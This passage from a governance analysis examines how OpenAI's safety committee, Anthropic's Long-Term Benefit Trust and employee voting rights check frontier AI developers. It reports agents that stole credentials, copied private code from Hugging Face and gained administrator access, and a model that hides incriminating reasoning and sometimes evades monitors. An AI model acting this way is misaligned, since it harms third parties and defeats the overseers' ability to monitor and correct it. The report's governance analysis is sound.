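About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code from Hugging Face, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

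OpenAI had tools that might have caught the problem. It concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. But it did not run its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations.

It is harder to say whether this broke the rule that only the mission counts. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant". Continuing an evaluation after a warning was certainly a safety decision, but no public evidence shows that anyone made it to save money or time. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June may simply have misjudged it. The rule binds directors, and nothing suggests that the question reached them.

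OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation, but not what the committee knew before 21 July. If the SSC had heard about the message board in May or the suspicious activity in June, it failed to stop a test that it probably had the authority to stop. It seems more likely that the committee had heard nothing and so lacked the information it needed, because the staff who saw the warnings did not understand them. Kolter has the right to see whatever the company's directors see, but that does not help when managers have not told the directors either.

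A power over releases also would not have covered the attack, which happened while the agents were running inside OpenAI, before the public could use them. A committee that first looked at the models shortly before release would have been too late. The SSC's authority does cover "model development", but the committee could use it only if it heard about trouble within days. That probably requires a few employees who report to the SSC and can read incident logs, and a rule that certain events are reported to its chair automatically.

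### Six weeks later

After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August, after setting stricter security requirements.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after announcing that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors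 when testers told it to.

There was some case for releasing Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model uses tools. A careful committee might have approved the release on these grounds. But if the SSC approved it, the committee has given no public reasons, and the overview does not mention the committee. Christiano joined six days later.

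At the end of September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. An Associated Press report in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns from the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The report does not mention the SSC.

OpenAI had several other reasons to be careful that month. It had just disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. California's attorney general had also announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The delay shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back an important model, but the SSC may have had nothing to do with it.

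### The missing report and a stock market listing

The memorandum requires the company to publish, at least once a year, a report that demonstrates progress toward its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and none seems to have appeared since. The coalition had asked that the report cover the SSC's part in the Hugging Face incident and every time the committee had delayed a model.

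OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. On the day of the restructuring, Altman called a listing "the most likely path" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI made a preliminary filing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

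A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N shares would keep their rights unless the Foundation agreed to change them, and the company would still need the Foundation's approval to issue most new shares that carry votes on directors. But new shares would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake and make it somewhat easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell to 15 percent, the other shareholders would need 78 percent of the remaining votes instead of 90 percent.

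The SSC's right of approval is less secure on paper because it depends on a contract with the company. The memorandum says the company cannot end the separate agreement on staff and resources without the Foundation's written consent, but it does not say this about the SSC's contract. It requires only that California's attorney general receive a copy of the contract and any material changes. The Foundation could replace company directors who tried to cancel the contract, but only if enough of its own directors were willing to vote against themselves.

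Public trading would also show everyone, including staff, how much each major delay lowered OpenAI's share price. On the other hand, OpenAI would have to publish its charter, and probably its main agreements with the Foundation, before it sold any shares. Investors might then be the first outsiders, apart from state officials, to learn exactly what the SSC can stop.

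## Who controls Anthropic since its stock market listing?

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, while OpenAI is still preparing to list. At the listing, two groups had more power over Anthropic than ordinary investors. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, cast just over half the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide. Only the trust is a guardian in the sense used so far, because the founders own a large stake in Anthropic and some of them run it.

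### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it traced the design to a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in its investment documents from 2021, soon after its founding. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company spent the intervening years looking for weaknesses in the legal structure. It then amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the trust holds.

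Anthropic's reasoning starts with people who have no contract with the company. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that account for harm to them, but a member of the public harmed by a cyberattack carried out with an AI model had no chance to do so. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on outsiders like these, and expected laws to lag behind. PBC status lets directors take the public into account but gives them no particular reason to do so, whereas directors who owe their seats to the trust would have one.

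Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events rather than supervise ordinary business. For example, they were to make sure that its leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and not simply rush them to market. Anthropic also argued that safety and sales usually support each other, since safety research needs frontier models, which take revenue to build. A trustee who accepts that argument will seldom see a reason to intervene.

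*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) was written by outside lawyers for the arrangement it describes. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised set amounts of money. The company wanted simple governance while it was young and more checks as its effects on society grew.

### Seats that stayed empty

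Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, by 2027. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, ahead of schedule, but the trustees were slower to use their rights.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post by loops (2026), lists the board as of early October. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held the two seats that common shareholders elected. Yasmin Razavi held one on behalf of investors. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned after about two years. Kreps probably left because of a conflict of interest, according to loops.

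Narasimhan had joined in April, so the trust's directors outnumbered the others for about a month before losing their majority again. For at least four months after that, the board had three of the trust's directors and three others. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have decided, much as a German chair does with a second vote. The trustees could have ended the even split at any time by filling the empty seat.

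The trust has had high turnover. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and only Neil Buddy Shah remains. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, the founding trustee who knew most about AI alignment, left in April 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's SSC. Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation have also left. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined later and has since left too.

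Shah's fellow trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Bernanke joined in the summer of 2026 and Stubbs in October. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the five trusteeships was still vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. Two of the four serving trustees had therefore been in post for less than six months when Anthropic went public.

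### Five kinds of share

The trust kept its board seats when Anthropic listed, but the listing added a new voting structure. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the share classes.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote |
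| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The LTBT (a single share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | The founders' company (a single share) | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Class N shares carry no control at Anthropic, unlike at OpenAI, where they give the Foundation its control. Anthropic has put about 847 million of its Class N shares, roughly 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable giving. The fund is separate from the trust.

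Class E, the least familiar of the five share classes, gives employees a say on a short list of questions, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. Employees cannot use Class E shares to elect directors or vote on ordinary resolutions. Class E also adds nothing to the wealth employees could gain from the shares they already own.

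Class F was also new. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the plan was meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. In its filing, Anthropic justified the shares by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan.

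The founders also have a more practical reason. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If they held only ordinary shares, they would lose influence with every gift. The Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent no matter how little of the company they own or how many new shares Anthropic sells.

### Two votes

Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares, and an investor proposes a resolution asking Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs the trust. The founders' single special share carries 50.1 percent of the total vote, which in this case is about 10.04 billion votes. If all Class A shareholders vote for the resolution and the founders vote their special share against it, it fails by 10.04 billion to 10 billion. If Anthropic then sells another billion Class A shares, the special share's votes rise in proportion. The prospectus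 warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote lets them choose only three of the board's seven directors. The trust fills the other four seats with its one share, and the general vote can neither elect nor remove those directors. If those four agree, they can outvote the other three on anything that a simple majority can decide, including who is chief executive.

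According to Zinner, the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four board seats. It can therefore fill only three of the seven seats by itself, which is not a majority.

Outside investors lost more from the listing than the trust did. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for investors, and Razavi still held it in October. The general vote now fills that seat, so the founders decide who holds it. Investors apparently did not mind much, given how the shares sold. Multiple share classes are no longer rare. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one.

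### If the founders fall out, or leave

The seven founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, Founder LLC, and decide by majority how to vote it. They can deadlock only if someone abstains, or if one founder leaves and the remaining six split three against three.

In a deadlock, the special share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of the Class A votes favour a resolution, 60 percent of the special share's votes also count in favour, and it passes. Ordinary shareholders, who have almost no power while the founders agree, could therefore decide the result if the founders quarrelled over, say, who should represent them on the board.

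The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, if four founders leave, two of the remaining three are a majority and can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote.

After the share disappears, ordinary shareholders will elect directors to the three seats that the founders now control, but not all at once. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, explains that the board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Many companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a bidder who buys most of the shares has to wait through several annual elections. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

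### Who can abolish the trust?

The rule for amending the trust's powers has changed since 2023, and part of it has never been public. In the original design, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the trustees and shareholders could amend those powers by agreement. The trustees and directors could also do so by agreement until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. This was the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter recommend to investors. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and set the required majority to rise as the trust gained power.

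The lawyers did not give the size of the majority. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025, and reports an alternative route that involved majorities of both the founders' shares and the preferred shares. Later reports put the figure at 85 percent.

Amazon and Google were less likely to reach such a majority between them than some critics feared, because the 75 percent count left out non-voting preferred stock. The founders were probably the bigger obstacle for investors. On the 2026 figures, the seven founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, perhaps 15 percent of the class. An 85 percent vote of ordinary voting shares could hardly succeed if all seven opposed it, at least until they had given away much of their stock.

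By the autumn of 2026 it had become harder to trace how other shareholders could override the trust. In the charter that applied just before the listing, loops found no provision for doing so. Shareholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Any means of dissolving the trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, also complained that the trust had enormous influence under undisclosed terms.

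After the filing on 26 October, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is believable. The founders' 50.1 percent should not be enough by itself, because the trust, as the only Class T shareholder, votes separately on charter amendments that would damage its rights. Overruling the trust therefore requires special terms, and a class of employee shares that votes only on specified protections would be a natural part of them.

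But Mowshowitz states this in one line of a summary that gives no percentages. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that any change to the structure would be very difficult and would need the agreement of several parties. The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives a threshold. We would treat the claim as a well-informed reading of the prospectus, not yet as an established rule.

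The threshold matters because roughly 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting Altman. If a bare majority of employees were enough to remove the trustees, founders who wanted them gone could probably win the vote within days. A rule that also required two thirds of the employees and most of the outside shareholders would give the trustees time to explain themselves and a fair chance of staying in office.

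If Mowshowitz is right, ending the trust would also now require the support of managers and staff. Under the earlier rule, it took shareholders with a very large majority of the voting power, who would have acted mainly to protect their money. The trust would be safer from investors, because no group of funds could abolish it over the founders' objection, but weaker against the people it is supposed to supervise. Anthropic's employees could defeat their board by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did.

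The filing also provides for the trust's share going away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL adds that if someone who isn't bound by the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That offers some protection, but those provisions bind directors only loosely.

### What the trustees can find out and do

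Trustees elect and remove directors, and they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly about the risks of AI and its effects on society. Popular AI reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trustees also have rights to information. Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain actions that could greatly alter the company or its business, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Under a 2023 agreement, the trustees can also ask for any information or resources they reasonably need, although the company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort.

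This right is broader than what many outside boards get, but a trustee can request the results of a safety test only if she has some idea that the test took place. The Hugging Face attack exposed the same weakness at OpenAI, where nobody outside the teams involved seems to have known what to ask about.

Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but the other accounts mention only a right to notice. This difference matters less if the trustees get enough notice to replace a director who disagrees with them. Suppose Anthropic tells them on Monday that it plans to transfer a powerful model to another company the following week. They can urge their four directors to stop the transfer, and if all four agree, it won't happen. If one refuses, the trustees cannot order him to change his vote. They would have to remove him, find a replacement and possibly obtain the extra approval,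 all before the transfer.

The known examples of notice do not include public releases. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule sending the decision on a dangerous model to Anthropic's board. The board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both members, but nothing public gives them the SSC's power to halt a release. The trust can replace the people in charge, which OpenAI's committee cannot do, but it has no direct control over a model.

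The LTBT's public record consists almost entirely of appointments. The trust doesn't have to file public reports, so outsiders know little about how often the trustees meet or what they have advised. The chair of OpenAI's committee testified under oath that the committee had formally asked for two delays. No similar account of the LTBT seems to exist. We know of no model, contract or policy that Anthropic has publicly said it changed because the trustees objected, though their private advice may have led to such changes.

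### A trustee joins the management

In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust and became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The trust's independence depends on the rule that trustees have no financial interest in the company, and executives at a company like Anthropic can expect a very large one.

There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. He had been a judge and had worked in government and universities, so Anthropic had obvious reasons to want him. But his successors now know that a trusteeship can lead to an executive post. A trustee who hopes for one has a reason to please the company, and the rule against financial interests doesn't cover hopes of a future job. Morley and colleagues mention no waiting period between the two roles in their account of the original rules. Requiring a gap of two or three years would place very little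 burden on the company.

The company is also involved in the choice of new trustees. The serving trustees elect them by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that committee's work, but it exempts companies whose board is controlled by one holder. Anthropic is exempt because the trust can elect most of its directors. The original rules also required the trustees to consult the chief executive and the directors about new trustees and to consider their views.

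None of this amounts to a veto. But trustees serve one-year terms, which their colleagues can renew without limit. A small group that has to reappoint itself every year while consulting the managers may drift towards people the managers like. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

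### Suppliers with shares but no votes

The listing came with a private sale of $26 billion in shares to seven technology companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Zinner notes that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All their new shares are Class N. Amazon didn't take part but owns 14.6 percent of the company from earlier investments, slightly more than Google's 13.4 percent. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain a vote, but only within the 49.9 percent that all Class A holders share.

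The suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. Some of the purchases also used up money they had already promised:

| Supplier | Bought at the listing | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 billion | Conditional financing falls from $20 billion to $10 billion |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic takes delivery of its chips and puts them to use |
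| Broadcom | About $1 billion | Supplies equipment and offers loans to help pay for it |

Broadcom earns money when Anthropic uses its equipment, could earn interest if Anthropic borrows to pay for it, and now gains if Anthropic's share price rises. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) treats such circular financing as a public concern, because people who own no AI shares would also suffer in a downturn.

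A supplier might be able to punish Anthropic for a cautious decision by the trust's directors. If they held back a flagship model for six months and revenue dropped, Google couldn't vote against the decision. But Anthropic can draw the remaining $10 billion only if it meets the conditions, and other contracts determine what happens if it falls behind on its rent. Zinner rightly cautions that even if a supplier has such rights, that doesn't show it has used them to apply pressure.

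The suppliers also have much to lose. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL gave before the listing, Google's stake would be worth about $200 billion, so it would be strange for Google to damage Anthropic over a $10 billion credit line. Anthropic also has several large suppliers and expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales, whereas OpenAI depended on one supplier in 2023. Anthropic's guardians could therefore probably withstand an unfriendly supplier for much longer than OpenAI's directors could. However, Google develops rival models, so it might mind a delay at Anthropic less than an ordinary investor would.

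### Weak, or only untested?

Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his objection. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four now serving come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, and none has made a career of AI safety research.

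This matters less because the trustees' main task is to choose directors, not to judge models themselves. A former central banker may judge well who will stand up to a chief executive. But the trustees also have to recognise when the directors they chose are failing, and Sutskever's experience at OpenAI shows how much overseers depend on other people's evidence when they cannot assess the facts alone. Hiring a few technical advisers would help, and the trustees' right to ask for resources seems broad enough to allow it.

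The secrecy is harder to defend. loops points to an unpublished voting agreement, separate from the trust agreement, that the trust has apparently signed and that might bind it to elect directors in certain ways. If it does, the trust's four seats could give it much less control than they appear to. In 2023, only the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders had the right to enforce the trust's terms. A member of the public who suspected the trustees of neglect could not read their duties or sue over them.

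Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to hold it up as an example. Three years later, there is little evidence of whether it works, because the trustees and the founders have not openly disagreed about anything important. This could be because the trust works well or because the trustees never push back.

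## Would votes for employees make an AI developer more careful?

OpenAI's employees had no votes in November 2023, but their threat to resign helped bring Sam Altman back within days. Anthropic's employees now hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Some American senators, European academics and AI policy researchers want to go further and let employees elect directors or veto certain decisions.

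One argument for giving employees votes is that they know what happens inside the company. Volkswagen's worker directors were poorly placed to hear about the cheating software, but at an AI developer the voters would include the people who write the software, run the safety tests and read the logs. Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs well before the Hugging Face attack became public. They misunderstood them, so a colleague on the board might not have helped that time, but an outside director had almost no chance of seeing them.

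Employees are also hard to replace. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to a union drive at Google DeepMind, reports that the company has made no layoffs in years because it is so worried about losing researchers. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the company's military contracts, told Steinhorn that the makers of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT could not withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance.

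### What staff have won so far

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided that June not to renew the contract, as Tech Jack Solutions notes in its timeline, and promised not to build AI for weapons. This is probably the clearest case of employees changing what an AI company sells. But the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise, which employees had no formal power to enforce.

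In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked AI companies not to use contracts to silence criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after internal channels had failed. A few weeks earlier, under public pressure, OpenAI had dropped terms that could take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company.

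Google DeepMind still had not met the first of these requests in the autumn of 2026. Liguori published her contract, which barred her for life from disparaging the company, and other staff protested too. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), Google said it would ease the terms for new hires. Steinhorn adds that Google is also looking at changing existing contracts.

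The union drive at DeepMind grew out of anger over the abandoned promise on weapons. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98 percent voted to seek recognition, and gives the London workforce as more than 1,000. Only union members voted, according to Computer Weekly, and Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not held a vote. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body.

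DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily, and talks through a public mediation service went badly. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December, Steinhorn was saying that 1,200 employees would vote soon.

Even if the unions win, DeepMind may not have to negotiate over military work, which the organisers care about most. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* quotes the company describing the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". British law requires an employer to negotiate on only those three subjects when the Committee imposes recognition. A recognised union could still press for an agreement on military work, but DeepMind could lawfully refuse.

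In 2026, employees of different companies signed two joint letters. In the first, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse Pentagon demands to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counts 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and two of its researchers publicly criticised it.

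The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among them, and both of their companies endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had also said the world might have to pace AI development. Signing the letter therefore took much less courage than opposing an employer would.

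Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count of the signatories by company, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023. Comparing it with the 2026 letter is a little unfair, because employees in 2023 thought their company might collapse within days, and many who did not sign in 2026 may have agreed with the letter or never been asked. Still, far more AI employees have so far acted together to save a company than to slow one down.

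The 2026 letter also helps to explain why, because its signatories wrote that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A researcher could sign that letter and still vote against a six-month delay at her own company because she expected a rival to take the lead. These five campaigns dealt with military work, freedom to speak and government policy, and none asked an employer to delay a model. Employee votes therefore seem more likely to restrict how a developer's models are used than how fast it builds them.

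### What a year's delay could cost an engineer

Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to vote against delay. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in her company's shares, and investors expect a return of 12 percent a year. If a delay simply pushes all the company's future profits back by a year, the company's value falls by about 11 percent (1 − 1/1.12), and her shares lose roughly $320,000 in value.

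If rivals also win customers permanently during that year, and the company's future profits are 30 percent smaller as a result, its value falls to 0.7/1.12, or 62.5 percent, of what it was, and she loses $1.125 million. A colleague with $200,000 in shares would lose about $21,000 in the first case and $75,000 in the second.

These holdings and percentages are assumptions, and a delay that prevented a disaster might well save the company money. Still, the engineer would face something like the smaller loss if every developer slowed down together, and the larger one if her company slowed down alone. An employee looking only at her shares could therefore support a coordinated slowdown and oppose a delay at her own company. Someone who worried only about rivals would take the same position, so a vote count would not show which reason an employee had.

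Her neighbour, who owns no shares, would get the same protection from a delay without paying for it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for making AI companies more democratic, warns that employees may not act in the public interest when a fairly small group of them stands to gain a great deal. When OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023, they were waiting to sell shares.

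Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and signed the right-to-warn letter, was ready to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. But a majority vote depends on the typical employee, and few people would make that choice.

A stock market listing may weaken the conflict for some staff, because they can sell their shares and buy other investments. An employee who has sold nearly all their shares would lose little if caution lowered the share price. New hires still have a lot to lose, because they usually have to stay for several years before they fully own their shares.

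### If the models do the work

DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. They have some reason to hurry, because a threat to walk out would lose much of its force if models could keep development going for months without most of the engineers. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in June that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase.

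Automation may give a few employees more bargaining power for as long as models need people to choose the research direction and check the results. Each of those people directs more work than before and is harder to replace, so fifty of them might be able to stop a company when it once would have taken a thousand. But keeping fifty people loyal with generous share grants also costs the company far less than keeping a thousand loyal, and with fewer people doing the work, fewer would see the warning signs.

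A legal right to vote would survive automation better than a strike threat, because it does not depend on employees being hard to replace. But Germany's thresholds for board seats count employees, so an AI developer with 400 staff and $10 billion in revenue would generally not have to give its staff any seats. A threshold based on revenue would close that gap.

Automation may also be the issue where employees' interests are closest to the public's. "Pacing the Frontier" describes the danger of rapid automated research, which also threatens its signatories' own jobs. German worker representatives have often fought to save jobs, and AI researchers might do the same. But their shares give them a reason to support automation, since a company that successfully automates its research could become much more valuable.

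### Proposals for worker seats

*Lifting Labor's Voice* (Strine, Kovvali and Williams, 2022) describes the main American plans, none of which Congress has enacted. The European proposal appears in *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, a booklet by the International High-level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which the Spanish government set up. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI published the booklet.

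| Proposal | Companies covered | Seats for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Work Act (Senator Tammy Baldwin) | Listed on a stock exchange | At least one third |
| Accountable Capitalism Act (Senator Elizabeth Warren) | Over $1 billion in yearly receipts | At least two fifths |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign plan | Large companies, listed or not | 45 percent |
| Spanish government's expert committee | 50 to 1,000 employees | One third |
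| Spanish government's expert committee | More than 1,000 employees | Half |

The expert committee cites Germany as its model for equal boards, but it wants the full parity of the coal and steel law.

Worker seats could weaken a check that a company already has. Anthropic's board has seven seats, and Warren's bill would give employees at least three of them. The LTBT could then keep its four only if the founders lost all of theirs. On a board of 15, employees would get six seats and the trust would need eight for a majority, leaving one for everybody else. If Anthropic gave up the trust's majority instead, worker directors and managers could together outvote the trust. OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive in 2023, so this is a realistic danger.

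The Spanish government's committee also proposes a veto for works councils over AI systems that change how people work. The company's board and the council would each have to approve such a system by a majority, and the company would pay for an AI expert to advise the council. The committee had ordinary employers in mind, but the rule could have its largest effect at an AI developer, which would need its researchers' consent before having its models take over more of its research.

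The Collective Intelligence Project suggests looser arrangements, such as staff committees with a say in decisions that managers now make alone, and a rotating council of experts and members of the public that could hold a board seat. A company could adopt any of these without a new statute, though in the United States a staff committee could conflict with labour law.

### The obstacles in American law

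Federal labour law forbids employers to dominate or interfere with labour organisations. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up puppet unions to keep out real ones, but Strine and colleagues explain that the same rule appears to block German-style works councils. They cite Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, who concluded that Congress would have to authorise such councils.

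The ban covers bodies that deal with the employer about matters such as pay, hours, grievances and working conditions. It might not cover a staff committee that only reviewed dangerous models. But safety work is hard to separate from working conditions. If the committee complained that testers had too little time, or that managers had punished someone for raising a concern, the company's legal position would be much weaker.

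A second problem is that federal law does not protect supervisors' right to organise, and it defines "supervisor" broadly. A researcher who assigns work to a team of six may count as one. Team leaders often know the most about a model's faults, but a company could generally dismiss them for helping their colleagues organise. A law on board elections that used the same definition would also deny them a vote.

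An ordinary union would not solve this either. Palladino (2019), in *21st Century Corporate Governance*, explains that American unions can bargain over terms of employment but not over how the company runs its business, so a union could not insist on negotiating about a model's release. Worker directors could vote on such questions. Palladino argues that only a federal statute could require every large company to have them, because state company law would become entangled with federal labour law. A company can still give workers board seats voluntarily.

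Strine and colleagues suspect that the bills' sponsors meant only workers in the United States to vote. DeepMind's London staff would then have no vote for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Even with a vote, they would be a small minority of Alphabet's employees, most of whom do not build frontier models. Strine and colleagues also note that if employees abroad could vote, a repressive government could pressure those in its territory. This risk is serious for a company whose models have military uses.

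In countries with codetermination, the law usually expects every director to consider workers and the public as well as shareholders. Most American companies have no such rule, which is a common obstacle for worker directors. The obstacle is smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic because they are public benefit corporations, so a worker director there could argue openly for public safety.

### A seat or a short list of votes

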